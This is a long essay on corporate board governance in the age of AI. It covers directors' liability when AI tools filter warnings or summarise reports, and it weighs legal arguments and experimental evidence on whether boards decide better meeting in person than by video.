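Matera, a scholar of company law, argues that AI now filters the warnings a board sees. In its analysis of the Star case, the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth also describes AI as a filter, and adds that it increasingly generates information too. Suppose the electrician's bank receives 4,000 complaints a year, and an AI tool picks the 20 most serious for the board. Three hundred of the complaints come from self-employed people whom the bank refused, but each looks minor on its own, so the directors see none of them.

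A shareholder who sued these directors would struggle, because the directors have a reporting system and cannot have consciously ignored complaints they never saw. The filter therefore protects them from liability when it fails, as long as they don't know it is failing. Star's non-executives benefited from similar protection, but there executives had done the filtering, and the court could at least hold those executives responsible for what they had kept from the board. If software filters out a warning, there may be no executive who knew about it.

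Matera's argument gives boards a strong reason to monitor the filter itself. At the bank, an auditor could draw 200 complaints at random from the 3,980 that the tool left out. About 15 would probably come from self-employed people, which is enough for a person to notice a pattern. If the auditor reported this and the directors did nothing, they would have ignored a warning, and the second kind of *Caremark* claim would become possible. However, the duty does not clearly require them to commission such a check. This creates an awkward incentive, because a board that never checks is safer in court than one that checks and then does nothing.

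### Independent judgment in Britain

The UK's Companies Act 2006 contains neither a business judgment rule nor a special right to rely on experts, though British judges are also reluctant to second-guess honest commercial decisions. Section 173 requires a director to exercise independent judgment, so he may take advice but must make up his own mind. Section 174 requires every director to show the care, skill and diligence reasonably expected of someone in that role, and a director cannot excuse himself by saying that he does not understand computers. A director who has more knowledge or experience must use it. A former data scientist on the bank's board would therefore have to notice weaknesses in an AI forecast that her colleagues could excusably miss.

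Directors who use AI can breach one of these duties without breaching the other. A director who reads an AI summary, thinks about it for an hour and reaches a foolish conclusion has exercised independent judgment, but perhaps not reasonable care. One who votes for whatever the chatbot recommends may breach section 173 even when the recommendation is excellent, although the company might then have lost nothing and have little to sue for.

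In *Madoff Securities v Raven* (2013), an English judge held that directors breach their duty if they let a dominant colleague bamboozle them into giving up their responsibility altogether. Bell thinks AI could bamboozle directors too, because its answers sound so confident. Unlike a dominant colleague, a chatbot has no seat on the board or power over anyone's career (a later section covers AI as a director). But directors who stop thinking because a chatbot sounds confident give up as much responsibility as those who defer to a confident chairman.

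### An acquisition approved from an AI summary

Legal scholars disagree about how much these rules need to change. Suppose the electrician's bank considers buying a smaller lender for €400 million. The lender has €1 billion of loans, mostly to self-employed people, and expects to lose 2% of that, or €20 million, every year. After those losses, it earns €40 million a year. The bank's finance team values it at ten times its earnings, or €400 million. If the losses rose to 3%, earnings would fall to €30 million and the value to €300 million, ignoring tax.

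This second calculation is on page 140 of the finance team's report. An AI tool summarises the report in two pages, which give the €400 million figure but leave out the 3% case. The directors read the summary, agree that the price looks fair and approve the purchase. Losses then rise to 3%, and the bank has overpaid by €100 million.

Montagnani and Passador argue that courts should defer to a board only where AI informs human judgment and does not replace it. Their test gives clear answers at the extremes. Courts would defer to directors who used the summary as a starting point, asked what would happen if losses rose and then discussed the answer, but not to directors who let a model decide whether to buy the lender.

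The bank's directors fall between these two cases. They made the decision themselves, so in one sense the AI only informed them, but it also removed the fact most likely to have changed their minds. If choosing the facts that matter is part of judgment, as Lee thinks, then the AI replaced some of theirs. Montagnani and Passador's test is a good start, but to apply it here a court would also have to ask which parts of the work the tool did and whether anyone checked them.

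Langenbucher, and separately Helleringer and Möslein, ask how far existing doctrine can adapt. In this example, the answer depends largely on who produced the summary. If the finance director presented it to the board, existing doctrine works quite well. The directors relied on an officer, and a court can ask whether she seemed competent and whether anything should have made them suspicious. Approving a €400 million purchase on the basis of two pages might be enough to raise doubts, as a 20-minute talk was in *Van Gorkom*. If a director made the summary himself with a chatbot, the doctrine works less well, because he had no officer to question and nothing in the two pages showed that anything was missing.

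In Australia the directors would probably invoke the statutory version of the business judgment rule. It requires them to have acted in good faith, had no personal interest in the deal, informed themselves as far as they reasonably believed appropriate, and rationally believed that the purchase was in the company's best interests. Bell considers it "extremely doubtful" that this rule could protect a director who simply adopts a chatbot's recommendation, since the reasoning has to be the director's own. The bank's directors did a little reasoning of their own, as they thought the price looked fair because it matched the valuation. They would have more trouble showing that they could reasonably believe two pages were enough.

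Some scholars expect that directors' duty to inform themselves will push them towards using AI. Möslein, quoted by Bell, suggests that this duty may evolve into a duty to obtain AI predictions. O'Malley expects courts to ask whether the directors used every AI tool that could have added value. On this view, the bank's directors might be at fault for using too little AI, because another tool could have tested different loss rates in seconds.

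Bell thinks it may be too prescriptive to require boards to consult the whole "universe" of digital information. He asks instead whether they have enough reliable information to make an informed decision. The example supports him, because the fact the directors needed was already in their own finance team's report. More predictions would have been useful only if somebody had thought to ask about losses, and a director who had thought of that could have asked the finance team.

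The directors would not have needed to read all of the report, either. Mondaq's *What the Star decision means for M&A in Australia* advises that the Star ruling does not call for radical change in how companies handle major acquisitions. A director could have read the valuation chapter in full and asked the finance director which assumption the €400 million depended on most. If the finance director had read page 140 and not just the summary, she would have named the 2% loss rate.

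## Why is it argued that people must deliberate face to face?

A bank director who doubts the price of a €400 million acquisition can e-mail the finance director and read her reply alone. Anyone who thinks the whole board should discuss the price in the same room has to explain why the other directors should take part and why they should do so in person. Judges, legal scholars and economists have offered several reasons, but most are reasons for having people decide, or for having them decide together, and would apply equally to a video call.

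### How the law stopped requiring a room

Traditionally, directors could bind their company only by acting as a board at a lawful meeting, not individually or even as a majority who had met privately. Church Law & Tax's *Pastor, Church & Law* still gives this rule for American churches. In *Lippman v. Kehoe Stenograph Co.* (1915), Delaware's Court of Chancery explained that a director may not send someone else to vote for him. The judge, quoted in ACC's *Board Governance in Times of Change and Disruption* (2025), a handout for company lawyers, wanted each director to have "the voice of every other director" as well as their votes.

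The judge argued that directors settle questions of policy, which require judgment, and that each can judge better after hearing the others. A proxy can cast an absent director's vote but can't contribute that director's experience, so he concluded that directors must attend. He added that directors were entitled to each other's judgment even if the vote would have gone the same way without it.

This argument supports the claim that directors must decide as a group more than the claim that they must meet in person. Both courts were explaining why directors cannot vote by proxy. One of them, quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly's *E-Mail Voting*, required a director's "physical presence", but neither had to consider a director who joined the discussion remotely.

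Delaware legislators later allowed directors to take part by telephone or other equipment if they can all hear each other, and Section 141(i) of the state's company statute counts this as presence in person. Law professor Stephen Bainbridge concludes that a board therefore cannot meet by text message alone, according to Pileggi (2024) in *Professor Bainbridge on Board Meetings via Electronic Communication*. National Law Review's *Does Delaware Discriminate Against the Deaf and Hearing Impaired?* (2024) discusses whether requiring directors to hear each other discriminates against people who are deaf or hearing impaired.

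Delaware boards can also act without meeting, but then every director must consent. The law firm DLA Piper gives the example of a seven-member board at which three directors attend a meeting and two of them carry the vote. Without a meeting, all seven would have to agree. Directors have been able to consent electronically since 2000, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Streamlining Board Approvals*. California also allows majority votes at meetings but requires unanimity without one, according to Allen Matkins' *When Someone Is Missing, Is Consent Unanimous?* The difference makes sense if meetings are meant to give dissenters a chance to persuade their colleagues before being outvoted. But the law does not require deliberation when nobody disagrees, since all seven directors can sign a form without speaking to each other.

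British law is at least as permissive about remote meetings. In *Byng v London Life Association* (1990), the Court of Appeal accepted that shareholders in different rooms could form one meeting if audio-visual links let them see and hear each other. For directors of private companies, the model articles (default internal rules that a company can change) make it "irrelevant where any director is or how they communicate with each other", provided each can tell the others what he knows and thinks. That wording would apparently let a board meet by text message. The directors can also decide without a meeting if they all agree.

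Directors can also be in the same place without holding a board meeting. In *Barron v Potter* (1914), a company chairman met the only other director at Paddington station, proposed some new directors as they walked along the platform, and used his casting vote to appoint them. An English judge held that this was not a board meeting because the other man had refused to take part in one. A Delaware judge reached a similar conclusion in 2007 about three directors who had agreed among themselves what to do. CalCorporateLaw's *When A Meeting Of Directors Is Not Meet* explains that nobody had formally called a meeting or taken a vote. Courts can be less strict with small companies. Stimmel Law's *Formalities, Minutes and Board Procedures* quotes a 1941 Californian ruling that informal decisions by all the directors and shareholders can be binding where that is how the company normally works.

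Delaware's statute does not even require a group, since it lets companies have a board of one, provided the director is a natural person (a later section covers AI as a director). A company's own bylaws can require more. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the Delaware courts held in 2020 that the last remaining director on a three-seat board could not act alone, because the bylaws required a majority of the directors to be present. The statute also lets directors meet by telephone. Legislators may have made these changes for convenience, without evidence that remote boards decide equally well. The history therefore shows that legislators no longer considered meeting in person essential, but not that it is useless.

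### Bainbridge's case for a committee

Most of a company runs on orders from above, but the board at the top works mainly by consensus. In *Why a Board?*, Bainbridge explains this by arguing that boards exercise judgment about complex problems, which groups often do better than individuals. Shareholders might do better still by giving control to the single best decision-maker, but they cannot reliably identify that person, so a committee is the safer choice.

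Bainbridge (2008) reviews the experiments behind this argument in *The New Corporate Governance in Theory and Practice*. In one, Alan Blinder and John Morgan had students draw coloured balls from a computerised urn and say which way the mix of colours had shifted. Groups of five were right 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for individuals, and were no slower. In another, 215 of 222 student teams scored higher on their course tests than their best member had scored alone.

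Frederick Miner's experiment is closer to a board's work. He asked 69 groups of four business students to imagine they had survived a plane crash in winter and to rank 15 items by usefulness. The groups did better than their average member but tended to do worse than their best. However, they did little better than chance at naming their best member, and their joint rankings were on average better than those of the members they named. This supports Bainbridge's point about shareholders, who know a chief executive far less well than these students knew each other.

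Researchers could mark the answers to all of these tasks, but the bank's directors may wait years to learn whether they should have bought the lender. Bainbridge acknowledges this. He also describes a weakness of groups called social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the work. In a rope-pulling study published in 1913, members of groups of eight pulled at only 49% of their individual capacity. A director can do much the same by skimming a 600-page report, believing that a colleague has read it.

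Bainbridge's other argument for having a group is about supervision. A board can dismiss the chief executive, which makes it more than a panel of advisers. If one person held that power, nobody inside the company would be watching that person. Directors can watch each other as well as the managers, so a lazy or compromised director risks losing his colleagues' respect. Meeting in person might help directors judge each other's effort, but it isn't part of the argument, and Bainbridge accepts internet calls as board meetings.

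Frank Gevurtz, another law professor, objects that the main decision-making group in most large companies is top management, as CNNMoney's *Is corporate governance really broken?* (2006) reports. If groups judge better than individuals, a committee of managers could provide that benefit without a board. His objection is weaker against the argument about supervision, since managers can't credibly supervise themselves.

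### How often boards disagree with management

Mutual supervision works only if directors are willing to object. According to Bainbridge's (2009) summary, Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried doubt that they are. They argue that a chief executive considerably influences who joins the board, and that directors who work closely with managers grow fond of them and learn to "go along" with bloated pay. Bainbridge also cites research against this account. In *Beyond the Board of Directors*, Alces (2011) says she thinks the board has "outlived its purpose", because typical directors of the largest multinationals spend about 17 hours a month on the job and receive almost all their information second-hand.

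Outsiders rarely see what happens at board meetings, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, obtained a year of detailed minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, at which directors made 1,422 decisions and heard 1,037 updates. When boards voted, they departed at least partly from the chief executive's proposal in 2.5% of cases and were not unanimous in 3.3%. (The paper's abstract gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive.) Managers offered a choice between two or more options in about 1% of cases, and the chief executive attended virtually every meeting.

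These figures suggest rubber-stamping but, like the 93% approval rate for Claude Code, don't prove it. Managers may drop proposals they expect the board to reject, and the minutes don't cover private conversations before the meeting. Directors were also more active than their votes suggest. They asked for further information on 8% of the issues and took an initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive's wishes. In at least two cases the board forced out a chief executive, which public information did not reveal.

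The sample is unusual because government ministers appointed the directors, most of whom received between $185 and $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach nevertheless think that boards elsewhere behave similarly, and they cite interviews with American directors that suggest the same. If they are right, management seldom loses an argument at a board meeting. Deliberation may matter more on the roughly one issue in 12 where directors change a proposal or raise something themselves.

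### Facts that only some directors know

One reason for directors to talk, and not just vote, is to pool information. Suppose all seven directors of the electrician's bank know that the finance team puts the lender's loss rate at 2% and its value at €400 million. Three of them each know something else. One has heard that the lender relaxed its checks last year, another that builders in the region are losing work, and a third that the lender keeps extending loans its customers can't repay.

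Each fact alone would raise the expected losses by 0.3 percentage points and cut the value to €370 million. Together they would raise the losses to 2.9% and cut the value to €310 million. If every director will approve the price unless she values the lender below €350 million, all seven will vote yes. Averaging seven separate valuations wouldn't help, because the average would be €387 million. The board will reject the deal only if at least two of the three directors share what they know.

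The argument depends on two assumptions, that group members know different relevant facts and that they will reveal them in discussion. When both are true, a group should exchange information before it decides, though it could do so by video or in a shared document.

The case for deliberating face to face depends on people speaking up, and conformity can keep them quiet. If the chair opens by saying that the price looks fair and four colleagues nod, the director who has heard about the builders may think it not worth mentioning. CNNMoney's *Still wondering what corporate boards are good for* (2006) quotes Bainbridge conceding that teams are prone to groupthink, a pressure to agree that keeps members from voicing doubts. If that happened, the bank would have done better to ask each director for a private note before the meeting. The directors would also have less knowledge to combine if all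 seven had relied on the same AI summary (a later section covers whether groups catch AI errors).

### Questions that a document cannot answer

A manager who has to defend a proposal to people who can question her has a reason to look for its weak points beforehand. Their questions may also reveal weaknesses she missed, because a good question often depends on the answer to the previous one. Once the finance director has named the 2% loss rate as the most important assumption, someone else can ask where that figure came from. The writer of a summary cannot anticipate every such exchange. On this argument, directors should be able to question the people who make a proposal, not simply approve their papers.

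In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight experiment, students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy, which gives the first step some support. But the argument would hold with only one director and one manager. More directors help if they think of different questions. Follow-up questions are quicker in speech than by e-mail, but people can also speak on a video call.

Meeting face to face gives directors the chance to ask questions, but it doesn't ensure that they ask them. The chair usually controls the agenda and can prevent questions, for example by allowing only ten minutes for an acquisition or calling first on the directors who like it. Trans Union's directors could have questioned Van Gorkom in person, yet they approved the sale without finding out that he had proposed the price himself.

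### Trust and signals in the room

The most direct argument for meeting in person is that directors are more willing to admit doubts to people they trust, and that trust grows through shared meals, corridor conversations and other contact that a scheduled video call leaves out. People in a room can also see who hesitates, who looks at whom and who has stopped listening. A board that meets in person should therefore hear more of the truth from its members and from managers.

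Directors who trust each other can also become reluctant to embarrass each other. Bebchuk and Fried objected that warm relations lead directors to go along with management, and dinners with the chief executive would presumably make those relations warmer. Trust among the independent directors may help them challenge the chief executive, but friendship with him may make that harder. A board could build this trust without as much of the friendship by meeting regularly without managers. ACC recommends such sessions, though for reasons unrelated to trust.

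People also often overestimate what they can read in a face. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined experiments in which people tried to tell lies from truth, and found that they were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see him. Directors may still be able to spot hesitation in a colleague they have known for ten years, but these results give little reason to think they could tell from the finance director's expression whether she was hiding something.

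Attending meetings in person also takes time. One of Alces's directors works 17 hours a month, or 204 hours a year. If he had to travel eight hours for each of eight meetings, travel would take up 64 of those hours, almost a third, which he could otherwise spend reading the valuation chapter. DLA Piper recommends written consent for routine approvals and urgent opportunities because it is quicker, although it thinks meetings help directors make better-informed decisions.

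Requiring everyone to attend in person also excludes people. The director who knows about the region's builders may be ill, live abroad or have a child to look after. The bank may lose a little trust if she joins by video, but it loses a fact worth €30 million if she can't take part at all. The argument from trust therefore supports holding some meetings in person, perhaps early in a board's life or before a difficult decision, more than it supports requiring everyone to attend every time. The next section covers experiments that measure the benefit by comparing meetings in person with meetings on screen.

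### Somebody to answer for the decision

Other arguments do not depend on people in a room making better decisions than anyone else. In *AI and Strategic Decisions*, Mozzarelli and Schneider (2026) argue that directors should not leave decisions such as mergers entirely to an algorithm. Nobody can specify in advance everything a good merger has to achieve, so whoever decides needs discretion, and companies need to hold those decision-makers accountable. Having a human merely monitor the algorithm's output is not enough. Mozzarelli and Schneider would keep people in command and design the AI around how they decide.

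If people alone can answer for a decision, by explaining it, accepting blame and losing their jobs over it, then people must make it. This argument supports requiring human decision-makers, but not requiring several of them. A single chief executive is arguably easier to hold responsible than seven directors. At naviHealth, spreading each decision over several people let all of them say that someone else had made it.

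Human accountability can also exist in name only. A director who signs whatever the model recommends gives shareholders someone to blame, but if he had no real chance to decide differently, he is a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a decision he did not control. So the argument justifies having a human decision-maker only if that person's oversight is meaningful.

Meeting in person may even make it harder to establish who was responsible. An e-mail discussion records what each director knew and said, while a conversation leaves only the minutes. ACC advises companies against keeping a transcript of board meetings, whether a person or an AI tool produces it, because suing shareholders might obtain it and quote it out of context. Directors may speak more freely without a transcript, but it will be harder to check afterwards whether they asked about the 2%.

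### Employees and others outside the boardroom

Companies make decisions that affect people who have no say in them. According to CNNMoney, Gevurtz's own explanation for boards is that they make large corporations acceptable to the public. This can be extended into an argument for deliberation, because people have more reason to accept power over them if those who hold it have considered their interests and can give reasons for their decisions. So the people who run a company should deliberate, preferably with somebody who can speak for those affected.

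Employees whom AI may replace are one example. In *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, Ahern (2026) writes that boards are choosing to replace workers with AI, and that employees have an "exceptionally limited" ability to enforce directors' duty to act in the company's best interests. She also discusses Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout's theory that directors mediate between employees, shareholders and others, balancing their competing interests well enough to keep them working together.

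Employees might reasonably distrust a mediator whom only the shareholders elect. The law professors Hayden and Bodie argue that defenders of powerful boards have confused how closely a board should follow its voters' wishes with who those voters should be. A board can deliberate carefully without including anyone who would lose a job as a result of its decision.

Germany's answer is co-determination, under which employees take part in governing the company. In a large German company, a supervisory board appoints and oversees the management board. In companies with more than 500 employees, workers' representatives generally fill a third of the seats on the supervisory board, and in those with more than 2,000 they fill half. Suppose the electrician's bank were German, had 8,000 employees and wanted to replace most of its loan officers with AI. Six of the 12 members of its supervisory board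 would represent employees. They could make the managers explain the plan and could describe cases the model had got wrong, such as the broken wrist. If the board split six to six in two successive votes, the chair, whom the shareholders' side can normally choose, would have the casting vote.

Co-determination therefore gives employees a hearing, information and votes, but not usually a veto. It supports the claims that decision-makers should be human and decide as a group, since a representative needs people to represent and colleagues to persuade. Shareholders may complain that it slows decisions, or that the employees' side has a conflict of interest when its own jobs are at stake. A more basic limitation is that it represents only employees, so the electrician and the other self-employed people the model rejects would have no seat.

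German law also gives some unusual support to meeting in person. Works councils, which employees elect to represent them in individual workplaces, normally have to meet in person. Since 2021 they have been allowed to meet by video, but their rules must give priority to meetings in person, a quarter of the members can block a video meeting, and the council must ensure that outsiders can't listen. A private room is valuable to people discussing their own employer even if it doesn't improve their decisions. Supervisory boards have more freedom and may vote in writing if no member objects.

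### Which arguments depend on results

| Argument | Claim it supports | Main objection | Does it depend on better decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors should hear each other before voting | Group | They can do so remotely | Partly; directors may also owe each other their judgment |
| Groups judge better than individuals | Group | Social loafing; managers could form the group | Yes |
| Directors supervise each other | Group | Loyalty to the chief executive | Yes |
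| Discussion pools separate facts | Group | Conformity | Yes |
| Managers must answer questions | Group, weakly | Control by the chair | Mostly |
| Presence builds trust and reveals signals | In person | Social ties, cost and exclusion | Yes |
| Somebody must be accountable | Human | Nominal or diluted responsibility | No |
| Affected people deserve a hearing | Human and group | Many remain unrepresented | No |

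If a single director with a good AI tool made better acquisitions than a board of seven, most of the case for group decisions would fail. An employee representative at the German bank could still object that nobody had heard her colleagues before replacing them, and a shareholder could still demand that a person answer for the price. But neither would have much reason to care whether the directors had met in person. Apart from a works council's need for privacy, the case for meeting in person depends on whether trust and signals lead to better decisions, which experiments can test.

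## Does meeting in person lead to better decisions?

In the best-known experiments, people who met in person came up with more ideas than people who met by video, but were no better at choosing among them. The evidence is mixed on whether people share more information when they meet in person. Many older experiments compared in-person meetings with typed messages, but a board that stops meeting in person will normally use video.

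### Typed messages

*Computer-Mediated Communication and Group Decision Making* (Baltes, Dickson and colleagues, 2002) is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies. It compared groups that talked in person with groups that communicated by computer, which at the time mostly meant typing. The computer groups made less accurate decisions, took longer and were less satisfied.

*An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research*, a 2004 review by Fjermestad, covers 145 experiments with group support systems, which are programs that let members post ideas, comment on them and vote. The most common result was no difference between groups using the software and groups meeting in person. Groups with the software did better in 29% of comparisons overall, and in 46% of those where members made a decision by writing to each other at different times. Groups that met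 in person agreed more and finished sooner.

Group support systems may have done better than ordinary typing because they also organize how people share their views. A program that collects everyone's view before showing it to the others prevents the chair's opinion from influencing those first answers. A board could do the same in a room with slips of paper, so these experiments partly test the procedure as well as the medium. Counting results also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one.

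Seeing one another seems to help teams make better decisions. Baker (2002), in *The Effects Of Synchronous Collaborative Technologies On Decision Making*, compared 64 remote teams. Teams that spoke made no better decisions than teams that typed, but teams with sound and video made better strategic decisions than teams with sound alone. The experiments that used typed discussion therefore probably understate how well a board could work by video.

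### Generating ideas

Melanie Brucks of Columbia Business School and Jonathan Levav of Stanford published some of the best evidence on video in *Nature* in 2022 (described in Andrews, *Thinking Inside the Box*, 2022). In the laboratory, they randomly paired 602 people, with some pairs in the same room and the rest on video. Each pair had five minutes to think of creative uses for a frisbee or bubble wrap, then a minute to pick the best one (Axios, *The cost of Zoom*, 2022). Pairs in the same room came up with 15% to 20% more ideas than pairs on video, though Daily Sabah's *Pandemic-era videoconferencing impedes creativity, study says* puts the figure at 14%.

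Brucks and Levav then ran a similar experiment with 1,490 engineers at a multinational telecommunications company, who proposed products the company might develop. Engineers in the same room produced about 15% more ideas, and their ideas got higher ratings for originality. The researchers left out engineers in Poland who had met in a hotel conference room, citing "rampant non-compliance", including a preoccupation with the hotel's coffee and cookies (Medical Xpress, 2022). Leaving out a group afterwards can hide an inconvenient result, but the researchers disclosed the exclusion, and it doesn't affect their laboratory experiment.

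Levav attributes the difference to where people look. In a room, either partner can glance at a poster and still be part of the conversation. On a video call, they share only the screen, and looking away seems rude, so they keep their eyes on it. Brucks and Levav argue that this visual focus also narrows people's thinking. In a podcast from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2024), Levav compares two lists of uses for a frisbee. A paint palette, a plate and a sled have little in common, while a plate, a coaster and a tray all relate to serving food. Pairs on video tended to produce more closely related ideas, like those in the second list.

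To test this explanation, the researchers put the same objects in every room, including a bowl of lemons and a poster of a skeleton, and filmed where people looked. People meeting by video looked at their partner almost twice as much as people meeting in person, and later remembered fewer of the objects. Those who looked around more and remembered more also had more ideas. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who have ideas easily may also tend to look around more.

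If Levav is right, directors could get much of the benefit without travelling, by not staring at a screen. Brucks suggests turning cameras off while people generate ideas. *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*, in Scientific American, quotes her as saying that her students felt "freer" when she asked them to do this. That is only an anecdote, but a board could easily try meeting by phone.

### Choosing

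Boards usually choose among options that managers have prepared, and video did not make people worse at choosing. Outside judges rated every idea for novelty and usefulness, so Brucks and Levav could measure how far each pair's chosen idea scored below its best one. Pairs on video chose slightly better in the laboratory, and the engineers chose equally well on video and in person. Levav thinks the narrow focus that video encourages helps with choosing, but he describes this result as weaker than the one about generating ideas.

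According to Scientific American, the ideas the engineers submitted were also no better when they had met in person. Brian Uzzi, a professor of leadership who co-wrote a commentary on the research, still prefers meeting in person, because being good at choosing ideas helps a team only if it has strong ones to choose from. His argument is reasonable, but if the extra ideas had helped the engineers much, their submissions would probably have been better.

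Picking a favourite from one's own list is also much easier than deciding whether to buy a lender for €400 million. The two partners had heard all the same ideas, and neither had much to gain from a particular idea winning. At the electrician's bank, the directors know different things, and the chief executive may badly want the deal.

### Sharing information

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment on groups whose members know different things. In their task, known as a hidden profile, the best option looks worse than another to individual members because each knows only some of its strengths. The group can identify the best option only if members share the information that they alone have.

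Suppose three of the bank's directors must choose between two candidates for finance director, Weber and Costa. Weber has six strengths, and each director has heard about two of them from a different referee. Costa has three strengths, all in the file that every director has read. Each strength is worth one point.

| | Weber's known strengths | Costa's known strengths | Preferred candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
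| Director A | 2 | 3 | Costa |
| Director B | 2 | 3 | Costa |
| Director C | 2 | 3 | Costa |
| All three, if they share everything | 6 | 3 | Weber |

If the directors vote immediately, Costa wins three votes to none. If only Director A reports what her referee said, B and C each count four strengths for Weber and three for Costa, and Weber wins two votes to one. Researchers score their own versions of the task in a similar way. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), for example, a favourable fact is worth +1, a neutral one 0 and an unfavourable one −1. The points determine a best answer, so researchers can check whether the group chose it.

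Stasser and Titus found that groups spend more time on facts that everybody already knows than on facts only one member knows. Probability explains part of this. Suppose each director has a one in four chance of mentioning any fact she knows. Each of Costa's strengths then has a 58% chance of coming up (1 − 0.75³), because all three directors know it, while each of Weber's has only a 25% chance, because only one director does. On average, each director would learn only one of the four Weber strengths she didn't know, and would end the discussion knowing three strengths for each candidate.

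*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, in which some of the facts needed to find the best option are known only to some members. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Groups decided better when they mentioned more of the facts that only some members knew, but whether they met in person made no difference to how many of these facts they mentioned or how well they decided.

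*A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams* (Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues, 2011) found that groups using e-mail or shared databases brought up more facts that only some members knew than groups that met in person. The correlation was 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but it came from only six comparisons. Groups that used video, telephone or instant messages did not clearly differ from groups that met in person. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues had expected writing to help because it gives people time to think and makes status less visible, so junior members feel less pressure to agree.

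A more recent experiment found that teams did better in person. In *Zooming in and zoning out*, Javalagi, Harris-Watson and DeChurch (2024) gave teams a hidden profile to solve in person, in person with face masks, or over Zoom. Teams in person without masks were the most likely to solve it, followed by teams with masks and then teams on Zoom. Masks hide much of a person's expression, yet the masked teams still did better than teams on Zoom, who could see each other's whole faces. Something other than facial expressions must therefore have helped the teams that met in person.

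DeChurch worked on both the 2011 meta-analysis and the Zoom experiment, although their results differ. The meta-analysis grouped video with telephone and instant messages, so its average could have hidden a problem specific to video. But in its three comparisons involving the richest tools, such as video, remote groups shared more information overall than groups in a room. The Zoom experiment alone isn't enough to overturn two meta-analyses, though it did test the kind of software that boards now use.

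### Building trust

Researchers often study trust with a social dilemma, a game in which each player earns most by being selfish but all of them earn more if everyone cooperates. In *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development* (2002), Bos, Olson and colleagues had groups of three play such a game and discuss it in person, by video, by audio or by typed chat. Those who typed cooperated least. Groups on video and audio did nearly as well as those in person, but they took longer to cooperate fully, and their cooperation broke down more easily when someone took advantage of it. Balliet combined many such experiments in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) and also found that discussion in person increased cooperation more than written messages did.

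Brucks and Levav, by contrast, analysed how their pairs spoke to each other and found as much trust and social connection on video as in person. But the partners worked together for only a few minutes and had no reason to betray each other, so the experiment did little to test their trust. *Remote collaboration in virtual reality induces physiological synchrony comparable to face-to-face interaction* found that people felt a stronger sense of being together when they met in person than by video, but that feeling may not make them more willing to admit a doubt.

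These results give a new board some reason to meet in person, since trust may grow more slowly on a screen. They are less relevant to directors who have worked together for ten years. Cooperating in a game about money also differs from challenging the chair, and a director who values harmony might readily cooperate but avoid saying that the price of an acquisition is too high.

### What happened when boards met remotely

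In *Remote Board Meetings and Board Monitoring Effectiveness*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared remote and face-to-face board meetings in China. When directors met remotely but at the same time, as on a video call, attendance was better and directors were more likely to dissent on proposals about monitoring management. Remote meetings were also associated with more effective investments and a closer link between poor company performance and the dismissal of the chief executive. Cai and colleagues found that meeting remotely reduced the pressure to conform on young directors in their first term and on directors with social connections.

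Disagreeing may be easier on a video call than in person, which is almost the opposite of what the argument from trust implies. In a boardroom, a new director can see the chair frown and notice that the senior directors have stopped taking notes, whereas on a video call everyone appears in a box of the same size.

However, these boards were not randomly assigned to meet remotely. Boards that often meet remotely may have directors who live far away and have fewer ties to the chief executive, and such directors might have dissented more in person too. Cai and colleagues circulated a version of the paper in 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain all of their results.

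European directors described remote meetings less favourably. Trond Randøy, Dennis Veltrop and Niels Hermes interviewed directors and chairs of Norwegian, Swedish and Dutch companies about the March 2020 switch to video meetings. The University of Groningen's *Studying the up- and downsides of virtual meetings on board decision making* (2023) reports that meetings became shorter and more frequent, and that individual directors offered less critical input. Directors monitored management much as before but contributed less to strategy. Many realised only after the switch how much they had used coffee breaks to work out compromises. Some said that online meetings were more to the point and saved travel.

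The interviews and the Chinese results are compatible. Cai and colleagues found more dissent on monitoring, which the European directors said had held up well. The directors said that strategy, which requires them to think of possibilities that are not in management's papers, had suffered. Thinking of such possibilities resembles the task at which Brucks and Levav's pairs did worse on video. Still, the directors were describing meetings held during a crisis, when much else about their work had changed.

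A survey by the US National Association of Corporate Directors found similar unease. Fortune (2020) reported that 45% of respondents thought virtual board meetings were less effective than meetings in person, while only 15% thought they were as effective. The most common complaint, from 72%, was the loss of nonverbal communication. Yet 93% said their own board had been able to govern effectively. These answers are good evidence of what directors missed, but weak evidence that their decisions got worse. The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were poor judges of how much AI had influenced them, and directors may be no better at judging how meeting in person affects their decisions.

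### How far students resemble directors

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from people very unlike directors. In the studies that Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues combined, 84% of the samples were students, and groups spent a median of 42.5 minutes together. The bank's directors may have known each other for years. They read papers before they meet, and they must keep working together after a disagreement.

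The advantage of meeting in person seems to shrink as group members spend more time working together. *Computer-mediated communication, compared to face-to-face*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, describes an experiment by Hollingshead and colleagues that lasted several weeks. When the groups were new, those that met in person were better at problems with a right answer than those that communicated by computer, but in later weeks both did about equally well.

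A newer meta-analysis, *The impact of virtuality on team effectiveness in organizational and non‐organizational teams* (2022), suggests that laboratory results may not apply to workplaces. Working remotely made teams less effective in 109 samples of teams from outside real organisations, but it had no direct effect on the effectiveness of teams from real organisations.

However, a board that meets eight times a year for three hours spends only 24 hours a year together, which an office team can do in a week. Directors who have met only on a screen could therefore remain near-strangers for years, and the results for new groups might apply to them for longer than to an office team.

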